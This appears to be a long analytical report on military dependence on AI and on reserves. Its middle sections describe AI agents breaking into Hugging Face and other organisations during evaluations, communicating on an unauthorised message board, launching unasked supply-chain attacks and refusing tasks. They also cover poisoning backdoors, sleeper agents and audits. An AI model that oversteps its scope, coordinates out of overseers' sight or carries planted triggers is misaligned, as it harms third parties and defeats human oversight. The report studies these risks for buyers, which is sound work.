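Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and warned of hidden biases and backdoors (secret ways into the software). He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its executives had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Having to make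 such a call would be a serious defect in any weapon that has to react within minutes. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage limits themselves.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed and cannot see how the Pentagon uses them, as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. According to Lin's order, this is because Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the copy then stays as it is. To change it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test and approve before use.

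The government did not rebut this account and eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere after deployment. That makes the account stronger evidence than an ordinary vendor's statement, because a well-funded opponent had a strong incentive to disprove it. But it is still Anthropic's own description of its systems, and the court did not send engineers to examine them.

The two usage limits were therefore weaker than the dispute over them suggests. Anthropic could not have enforced them technically or detected a breach. It could only have gone to court or declined to sell the next version.

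An assessor should ask where each piece of software runs. A satellite service stops within minutes when its owner disconnects a terminal, but a model on the army's own computers keeps working and gradually becomes outdated. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models, a supplier who withholds one version can put the department behind its own standard in a month, even though the older version still works. A state that buys from abroad is more exposed, because it has no equivalent of the Defense Production Act to use against a foreign company, and the company's own government may forbid the next sale.

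### Why two courts reached opposite results

Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found that the designation did not fit the statute behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but found that it may not impose penalties this broad on a supplier for its opinions.

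On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), on which it rests, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority's argument, as several law firms have summarised it, runs roughly as follows:

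1. To manipulate something can simply mean to arrange, operate or control it, so the statute does not require malice.
2. Anthropic controls what Claude will and won't do by training it. It therefore does not matter that the company loses access after delivery.
3. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use.
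4. A refusal during a battle could cost lives.
5. The court only has to decide whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it gives the government the benefit of the doubt on national security.

In his majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes a similar worry from him at the hearing in May, that "the model is still unpredictable".

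The third step is the weakest. The refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic and the agency resolved the problem. The California record shows only that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. According to Lin, such an update would be a whole new model that the Pentagon tests first.

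Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she read FASCSA as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as the other statute and would have ruled that Hegseth had used it unlawfully. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate", which ends a list of hostile acts, should also mean a hostile act. The majority's reading has no obvious limit, because every AI company trains its models and any trained model may decline something. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

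Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute supporting the Pentagon, reasonably objects to the uncertainty for planning when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. But a written limit is easier to plan around than an unexpected refusal, because the army knows about it years in advance. An unexpected refusal is also more dangerous in battle, and it can come from a model whose supplier accepted every clause the Pentagon wanted.

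Neither court had figures for how often Claude Gov refuses, and an average rate would be of little use unless they also knew which requests it refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 1% of 10,000 requests. Staff officers can do that work by hand if the 100 refusals are scattered across tasks, but if all 100 concern chemical weapons, the unit that protects troops from gas loses the model's help during a gas attack.

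The litigation continues. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. For now, Lin's injunction blocks one designation and the other stays in force. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

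### What it took to replace one model

The Pentagon ended this relationship itself, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, so the conditions were better than they would be if a supplier left on hostile terms. The Pentagon's experience is still a rare measurement of how long a large force needs to replace an AI supplier.

Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Claude had no direct connection to weapons. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it simple to swap one model for another, but the work around the model was slow.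 Palantir had built prompts and workflows for Maven with Claude and had to rebuild parts of its software, as CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March. The replacement also needed new security approvals. Users who knew Claude's typical mistakes had to learn those of another model, and until they did, they might check for the old mistakes and miss the new ones.

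The six months ran out in late August. On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and was embedded in Maven.

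These accounts conflict over Maven, and nobody has published records that would show which is right. Michael had reason to present the transition as easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred the old tool. It is also unclear what Michael's 90% is a percentage of. If it counts programs, the remaining 10% could be trivial or could include the ones commanders used every day.

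The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, which is a long time in a war, and could do so only because Claude kept running while the replacements arrived. Michael said that soldiers using Maven like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find xAI's Grok faster than both. If he is right, the force ended up with better tools, but it would still have had a gap if Claude had become unavailable on the first day.

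Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Michael told CNBC that he wanted "diversity of supply", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

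Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon well against a dispute with any one of them, but it does not provide eight independent models. Some of the suppliers mainly provide computing infrastructure, and models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Nvidia and Reflection are not fully separate, because Nvidia backs Reflection. A dispute with SpaceX could threaten access to both a model and Starlink. The new suppliers may also impose their own limits. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added guardrails on surveillance after a public backlash.

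More suppliers also mean more testing. At a hypothetical rate of one new model per company every two months, the Pentagon would have to evaluate 48 models a year from eight companies, compared with six from a single company. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

### Agents that exceeded their orders

A model can also disobey by doing more than its users asked, even if it refuses nothing. The best evidence of this from 2026 concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. None of the systems described here was a weapon, and most of the incidents happened during tests.

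In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

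The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. An army that took as long to identify its own agents as the attackers might spend that time looking for a foreign enemy.

Anthropic's models have behaved similarly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. Switching from one of these companies to the other would therefore not have removed the problem.

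The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a task in a fully simulated network. It recorded how often they also carried out, unasked, a supply-chain attack against targets outside the task, which means tampering with software that others will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is about 97% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

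The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so ordinary customers should see lower rates. But a military customer that wants a model for cyber operations may ask for weaker filters, which would bring it closer to the tested conditions. The comparison also shows that a newer model can be both more capable and less obedient.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the next version's public release, planned for October, after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision is mildly encouraging, since the tests caught the problem before release and the company gave up revenue by acting on them. It also means that the developer, which knows the model best, could not fix the fault in time.

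The Hugging Face case has almost no relevance to a recognition model in a drone, which takes in images and returns a label or a position. Such a model cannot write messages to other drones or look for another way to complete its mission. The case is more relevant to software that plans strikes, manages supplies or attacks enemy networks, because that software may run on the same commercial models with similar tools.

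Two features of the cases probably carry over to such systems. First, the agents' limits were either instructions or a separation that their owners had wrongly assumed, and neither worked as a physical barrier would. Second, hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, though about 500 did not join, so disobedience can affect many machines at once, as other shared faults do. However, these agents were working on cyber tasks, which test their skill at breaking into systems. An agent that schedules fuel deliveries may have far less occasion to attack anybody.

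### Behaviour that someone planted

Nobody planned what the agents at Hugging Face did, but someone can also build disobedience into a model deliberately, so that it behaves normally until it meets a trigger such as a particular phrase or date. A leader or company chief might order this, and a foreign intelligence service or a single employee with access to the training data might do it themselves.

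Planting a hidden behaviour in a model takes surprisingly little tampered data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* in October 2025. They found that about 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet it needed no more tampered documents. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be very hard for a large model.

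The models merely produced gibberish when they met the trigger, which was harmless in the experiment but would put a headquarters' model out of action. They were much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and nobody has shown that the same number of documents would plant something as complicated as loyalty to someone else. Later training may also weaken such behaviour, but a force can't count on that. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviour, and that one form of that training taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

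A buyer cannot practically guard against tampering by reading a model's training data. For illustration, suppose a model learned from 100 million documents, 250 of which were tampered with. An inspector who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of picking even one tampered document, and may not recognise it.

Audits of the finished model do better, but their success depends on what the auditors can access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams had three days to find an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Lin's order describes the Pentagon's evaluations as tests of how Claude responds to prompts, which sounds closer to what the fourth team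 did.

AI auditors could do this work faster than people but have been less successful. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025), an AI investigator found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the results of many investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The auditors' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a good result against one kind of tampering may not hold for another.

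Suppose a buyer thinks a model has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of carrying planted behaviour, and that an audit would find it 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance only to about 0.6%. If the audit found such behaviour 75% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.25%. These detection rates may be too high, because the auditors knew they were looking for something, and a hostile service would probably hide its work more carefully than researchers who want to learn from the exercise.

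### What a buyer can check

**Before delivery**, while relations are still good, the buyer can agree with the supplier on what happens if they fall out. The contract should specify whether the army may keep using the version it has after a dispute, for how long, and who can approve an exception to a usage limit at any hour. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can still shut it off, regardless of the contract.

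Refusals are the easiest problem to measure. The army's own staff should test the exact model version they will use on several hundred real tasks of each kind. By the 3/n rule, 300 varied tasks without a refusal put the refusal rate for that kind of task below about 1%. Testing 20 kinds of task this way takes 6,000 trials, which software can run in hours. People then have to read a large share of the answers, because a model may give a polite but useless answer instead of refusing.

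To test for overreach, the buyer can put forbidden targets within easy reach in a simulated network and count how often the model touches them. The trial should use the same filter settings as in service. It should also use as many agents as the army plans to deploy, since a trial with one agent could not have revealed a message board that 1,200 agents shared.

To check for planted behaviour, the buyer should ask who could have changed the training data, and give outside auditors the weights and the data as well as the finished product. Many suppliers will resist, because the weights are their most valuable secret. A buyer who accepts a refusal should trust an audit that finds nothing much less. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. They said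 this about Claude, but it is equally true of the models that replaced it.

After delivery, technicians can compare the digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the version the army tested. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, so the comparison will reveal any later change to the file, but not behaviour that was already in the tested version. Somebody also has to read the records of refusals and of actions outside the model's scope, and the army has to repeat its tests whenever it installs a new version.

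The buyer can rehearse the withdrawal of a model as it would the loss of a link. One headquarters could work without the model for a week while observers record which tasks stop and how long staff take to do the rest by hand. The Pentagon learned much of this about Claude only after ordering its removal.

Some doubts will remain however much the buyer spends. Tests can reveal misbehaviour, but no current test can prove that a model has no hidden trigger, because there are too many possible phrases and situations to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well partly because it is being tested. Testing a model also cannot predict what its supplier or customer will do. In January 2026 Claude was running on classified networks with the Pentagon's approval, but by October it was no longer running on them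 because of a dispute over two contract clauses.

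## Measuring the reserves behind the front line

After estimating how many machines a state could lose to faults, capture or disobedience, an assessor has to work out what the state would have left to fight with. Territory, stocks, industry and people each need their own measure, because plenty of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another.

| Reserve | Useful measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
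| Territory | Share of the time that a vital site keeps working under attack | Kilometres from the front |
| Stocks | Days until they run out | Number of items in store |
| Industry | Output that continues after a supplier stops delivering | Planned output |
| People | Number who can fight now without the machines, and the time it takes to train more | Number in uniform |

### How far distance still protects

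On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to The Insider, the SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 34% of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers.

The verified losses are much smaller. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the most likely toll at 12 destroyed aircraft: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. US officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). A senior NATO official counted 40 damaged aircraft, of which 10 to 13 were beyond repair (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). The NATO official's count of hits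 almost matches the SBU's, so much of the gap comes from treating every hit as a loss. Russia's deputy foreign minister claimed that the drones had destroyed nothing and that Russia would restore every aircraft (Reuters, 2025), but satellite images of burnt-out bombers make that hard to believe.

Even the verified count depends on which images an analyst uses. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images showed no significant damage at two of the four bases, although SBU footage shows drones reaching aircraft there. Some drones may have failed to explode, or the damage may have been too small to see from space. At Belaya, one scorched Tu-95 looked undamaged two days later, apparently because the Russians had cleaned or replaced it.

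Seven bombers are about 13% of the 52 Tu-95MS that the Federation of American Scientists estimated Russia had, though that estimate is uncertain. The loss is permanent, because Russia no longer builds the type. Distance didn't protect the bombers, but the SBU needed a year and a half to prepare the attack, so Ukraine could not repeat it every month.

In 2026 Ukraine used drones that fly the whole way to their targets. Arab News' *Ukrainian long-range strikes spreading across globe* (2026) counts nearly 500 strikes on targets more than 500 kilometres away by 20 November, more than in the first four years of the war combined. On 11 November drones attacked Omsk, which has Russia's largest oil refinery and is 2,500 kilometres from Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest oil refinery slammed by drones in 8-hour attack* (2026) notes that Ukraine had already struck the refinery in July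 and October. The refinery at Syzran, which is much closer, had been under attack since at least August 2025. Omsk's extra distance therefore seems to have delayed attacks on it by about a year, though two refineries are too few to establish a pattern.

The share of time that a site keeps working is a better measure than its distance from the front. If repairs take *R* months and a successful attack comes every *T* months, the site works for 1 − *R*/*T* of the time. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Russia spent two months repairing Syzran and another refinery after attacks in September, and that drones set both on fire again in late November (Defence24's *Ukraine has hit Russian refineries and an airport. More successful deep-strike attacks* (2026)). If repairs take two months, a refinery hit every six months works two thirds of the time, one hit every three months works a third of the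 time, and one hit every two months never works. Distance still helps if it makes *T* longer. It gives air defences more time to react and forces the attacker to load more fuel and less explosive.

Rystad Energy, a research firm, estimates that Russian refineries processed 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day on 23 November, about half as much as on 30 October (Hindustan Times' *Russia's oil refinery runs plunge to lowest in over two decades*). That drop is close to the 55% of refining capacity that Zelensky claimed was out of action (YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days*, 2026). Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) puts the capacity that attacks "affected" at around 60%, but this kind of count overstates the loss because some refineries were already running at reduced rates and others restarted quickly.

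Rystad's estimate also implies that Russia was refining about 5.3 million barrels a day at the end of October. In September the International Energy Agency had forecast only about 4 million for the next 18 months, partly because spare parts were taking longer to arrive, according to BlackSeaNews' *Росія може залишитися без 30% нафтопереробки на півтора року*. Unless the two organisations measure output very differently, the refineries recovered faster than the agency expected and then lost those gains within a month.

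None of this has stopped the Russian army. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine has expanded its long-range strikes deep inside Russia* (2026) notes that nobody has established a lasting effect on the army's operations, and quotes Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, as saying that long-range strikes cannot win the war alone. Russia used to export much of its fuel, so it could restrict exports and keep the army supplied. That surplus was also a reserve, though a count of military stocks would not have included it.

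Size can also work against the defender, because air defences have to cover more places. In 50 days Ukraine hit 40 oil and arms industry sites, including a factory in Siberia that makes missile propellant, according to Exame's *Ucrânia amplia ataques de longo alcance e atinge alvos russos* (2026). A machine force may have fewer vital sites than an oil industry, so each one matters more. If a state trains all its models in one computing centre that takes a year to rebuild, one successful attack a year is enough to keep it shut.

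### How long a stock lasts

The basic calculation for a stock needs only three numbers:

days left = stock / (daily losses − daily production)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 50,000 drones, loses 3,000 a day and builds 2,000. The stock shrinks by 1,000 a day and lasts 50 days. If an embargo on parts halves production, the stock shrinks by 2,000 a day and lasts 25 days. If production matches losses, the stock never runs out. Every launch of a one-way attack drone counts as a loss, whether or not the drone hits anything.

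The answer becomes unreliable when losses and production are nearly equal. If the same army lost 2,100 drones a day, its stock would last 500 days, but a 5% rise in losses would cut that to 244. Few analysts know an enemy's losses to within 5%, so here they should give a wide range or admit that they cannot tell.

An embargo may also take time to have an effect. If the factories in the first example hold enough parts for 30 days, the army still has 20,000 drones when production falls, and these last another ten days, for a total of 40 days instead of 25. But some of the stock may be useless. If the enemy already jams the radio frequencies that half the drones use, or a common-cause failure disables half the stock, only 25,000 drones count, and they last 25 days even without an embargo.

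Analysts often misjudge reserves by counting the stock and ignoring production. In 2022 Ukrainian and Western officials repeatedly suggested that Russia would soon run short of precision missiles. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *How many more missiles does Russia have*, counts at least 1,858 missiles fired at Ukraine between the start of 2026 and 27 August, or almost eight a day. A nearly empty stock in 2022 could not have supplied them, so Russian factories must have been building missiles at a considerable rate.

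### How many drones each side builds

Drone production figures vary so much that they are hard to use in the formula. Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine builds 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) estimate production at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026.

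The figures for Russia, which come from Ukraine, differ even more. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia plans to build over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). But Ukrainian intelligence estimates Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026).

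| Figure | Drones a year | Drones a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Zelensky's claim | 10 million | 27,400 |
| Ukraine in 2026, independent estimate | 5 to 6 million | 13,700 to 16,400 |
| Russia in 2026, plan reported by Ukraine's defence ministry | Over 7 million | Over 19,200 |
| Russia, estimate by Ukrainian intelligence | 1.2 to 1.8 million | 3,300 to 4,900 |

Depending on the figures used, Ukraine builds between 0.7 and eight times as many drones as Russia. Portal Obronny reports that Ukraine has 1.3 times as many strike drones on the battlefield as Russia, which fits the higher estimate of Russian production better than the lower one. The figures may also cover different types of drone, since some include only FPV drones. Ukrainian officials have reason to quote high numbers for both sides when they ask allies for money, because a large Russian programme shows the need and a large Ukrainian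 one shows that the money would be well spent.

The United States is far behind both. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by most accounts it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army, which was then buying about 50,000 drones a year, wanted at least a million within two to three years. Another Pentagon programme, Drone Dominance, has ordered a further 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, as UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports. Even on the independent estimate, Ukrainian factories build that many in little more than two hours. The order is one of several, but the Army would still need to buy many times more drones to fight as Ukraine does.

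### The parts inside them

More factories would not solve the problem without parts for the drones. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, concludes that mass production of autonomous drones would require substitutes for Chinese components, and that these substitutes do not yet exist. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects a war with China to remove many bureaucratic obstacles, but not all the technical and industrial ones. Once a war begins, it might be too late to start addressing those that remain.

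China makes roughly nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which drone motors need, and most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. It has already used this position. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that supplies the US Army. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some magnets, and by May its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier.

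A war over Taiwan might stop production or shipping of the advanced chips that run AI models just when American forces needed replacements. The Nvidia module in the Zaporizhzhia drones is an American design, and most processors of this class are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so China could not simply refuse to sell them.

The price of a part is a poor guide to its importance, since a missing $10 motor grounds a $500 drone. For each part, the assessor should compare how long the stock would last with how long a new supplier would need to start production. If supply stops when factories hold 60 days' worth of motors, and a new motor plant takes 300 days to open, the factories can't finish any drones for 240 days. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said it had built entirely from Ukrainian components. This shows that local parts can replace imports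 in small numbers, though the magnets in the motors probably still came from China.

Both Ukraine and Russia buy Chinese parts. If China cut off only one of them, it could decide which side's stock ran out first.

### People who can fight without the machines

If an army loses its machines, it needs people who can take over before the front collapses. Training them takes much longer than building a small drone:

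| What the army needs | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| An FPV drone, with all parts in hand | A few hours |
| A Ukrainian recruit with basic training | 51 days |
| A Russian drone operator | Two months, cut from three |
| A US Army infantry soldier | 22 weeks |
| A US fighter pilot ready to join a combat squadron | About two years |

The figure for Russian operators comes from Portal Obronny. People trained in any of these times still lack combat experience. In the example above, the drones last 50 days. If the army starts a 22-week infantry course on the first day, its new soldiers arrive 104 days too late. With a 51-day course they arrive only one day late, but they are beginners without experienced sergeants to lead them.

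Instructors may be even scarcer than recruits. Suppose an army has cut its infantry to 5,000 and can spare 500 as instructors, each of whom trains ten recruits at a time. It gains 5,000 soldiers every 22 weeks, so training 50,000 takes over four years unless it quickly turns some of the recruits into instructors. A small infantry force is therefore a more valuable reserve than its size suggests, because it can train a larger one.

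Drone forces also need many people. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says that Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 soldiers by the end of 2026, Portal Obronny reports. Some of these soldiers could fight as infantry if their drones stopped working. But a few weeks of drone training does not prepare a soldier to storm a trench, and an assessor should not count the same person as both a drone operator and a reserve infantryman.

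### Skills that people no longer use

Trained people lose skills they do not practise. Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined dozens of studies in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998) and found that performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person then did worse than about 92% of the group had done before the break. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones.

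Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who used automation every day. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), they put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. The sample was small and flying an airliner differs from combat, but the result suggests that soldiers who have relied on AI might still shoot accurately without it while struggling to plan an attack or direct artillery.

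By 2006 the US Navy had largely stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, because GPS was easier and far more accurate. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the Naval Academy in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. The books and sextants still existed, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. An army that had disbanded its last tank units would find it much harder to rebuild them.

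Navigation by the stars is also a limited fallback, because it needs a clear sky and typically gives a ship's position only to within a mile or two. That is enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. The assessor should record whether a fallback exists, what it can do, and when the crews last used it for a whole day.

### Whether budgets leave them weapons

People also need weapons that still work. Responsible Statecraft predicts that the Pentagon will spend most of its procurement money on autonomous or "optionally manned" systems such as the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle that can operate with or without a crew. Such a vehicle could be the fallback if a crew can drive, aim and fire it with the network off.

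The budget does not yet confirm the article's prediction. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1% of the roughly $1 trillion total. That share may well have risen since, as the Pentagon now plans a command for autonomous warfare. In 2025 the Army also cancelled the M10 Booker, a new crewed light tank, while ordering drones for every division. However, a major reason for the cancellation was that the tank was too heavy.

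Counting the vehicles, radios and shells that a unit could use tomorrow with the network off is a more useful measure of reserves than total spending, because the money for a crewed vehicle may buy one that cannot move without a software licence.

### The case that machines add depth

Machines can take over some of the most dangerous work. Leaked Russian registry data include nearly 500,000 military deaths in the war up to late September 2026, according to UA.News' *Overnight, Ukrainian defense forces struck a Russian airfield and an oil facility* (2026). Russia has enough people to go on fighting after such losses, but no humane government would want to use that kind of depth. Zelensky said that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that each mission saved a life. This is an exaggeration, since most soldiers sent on such missions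 would have survived. But even if only one mission in 50 would have killed a soldier, the robots saved about 440 people. In April Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry.

An army can replace small drones far faster than it can replace people. Even on the independent estimate, Ukraine builds more than 400,000 a month, so a force that lost 100,000 in a bad month could replace them in about a week. Drone production does not always need purpose-built factories. In 2023 Russian state television showed the makers of the Lancet attack drone working in a former shopping centre. Small workshops are also easy to move and spread out, so an enemy cannot shut down production by hitting a few large sites.

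Software is the best part of the case. A pilot's skill takes years to build and is lost when the pilot dies, but engineers can copy a working model onto 10,000 drones at almost no cost. If one unit discovers a new kind of Russian camouflage, the next update can enable every drone to recognise it. A human army can't spread a lesson as quickly or be as sure that everyone has received it.

These advantages make a machine force very hard to wear down if it loses machines one at a time, but they fail when the replacements have the same fault as the machines they replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy finds a camouflage pattern that cuts the drones' hit rate from 40% to 4%. The 50,000 drones in store can then do only as much as 5,000 could before, and the 2,000 that the factories still deliver each day can do only as much as 200 could.

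Whether the force has depth then depends on how fast engineers can correct the fault. Retraining and testing the model might take three weeks. If a technician then needs ten minutes to load it onto each drone, 100 technicians working ten hours a day can update the whole stock in just over eight days. The force would return to full strength after about 29 days, much faster than an army could retrain 50,000 soldiers. But if the front can hold for only ten days without effective drones, something else has to defend it until the updated drones are ready. A faulty motor or battery would take longer to correct, because a software update can't repair it and a converted factory using the same part would build more defective drones.

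The assessor should therefore count the reserves separately for each failure that could stop the front line, leaving out everything that the same failure would stop. A hypothetical army might have 50,000 drones that run one model, 10,000 that run a different model, and 3,000 trained infantry with their own radios and paper maps. All the drones need the same satellite network. If the first model fails, the army has 10,000 drones and the infantry in reserve, but if the satellites fail, it has only the infantry.

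## Comparing an all-machine force with a mixed one, and choosing safeguards

A state with a fixed budget can spend all of it on machines, or it can buy a mixed force, with fewer machines and some human-crewed units that can fight without the AI systems. The mixed force is usually smaller and puts more people in danger. Whether it is still the better buy depends on how large the crewed part is and what goes wrong with the machines. A simple model of combat is enough for a first comparison.

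### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published his square law in 1914. In a sword fight, he reasoned, one man usually faces one man, however many others stand behind him. With guns, several men can shoot at the same target, so the larger side gains more than its numbers suggest. For two sides with equal weapons, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each unit knocks out enemies at a steady rate *k*, so a side's losses per minute are *k* times the number of enemies still shooting.
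2. If the sides have *A* and *B* units, then d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*.
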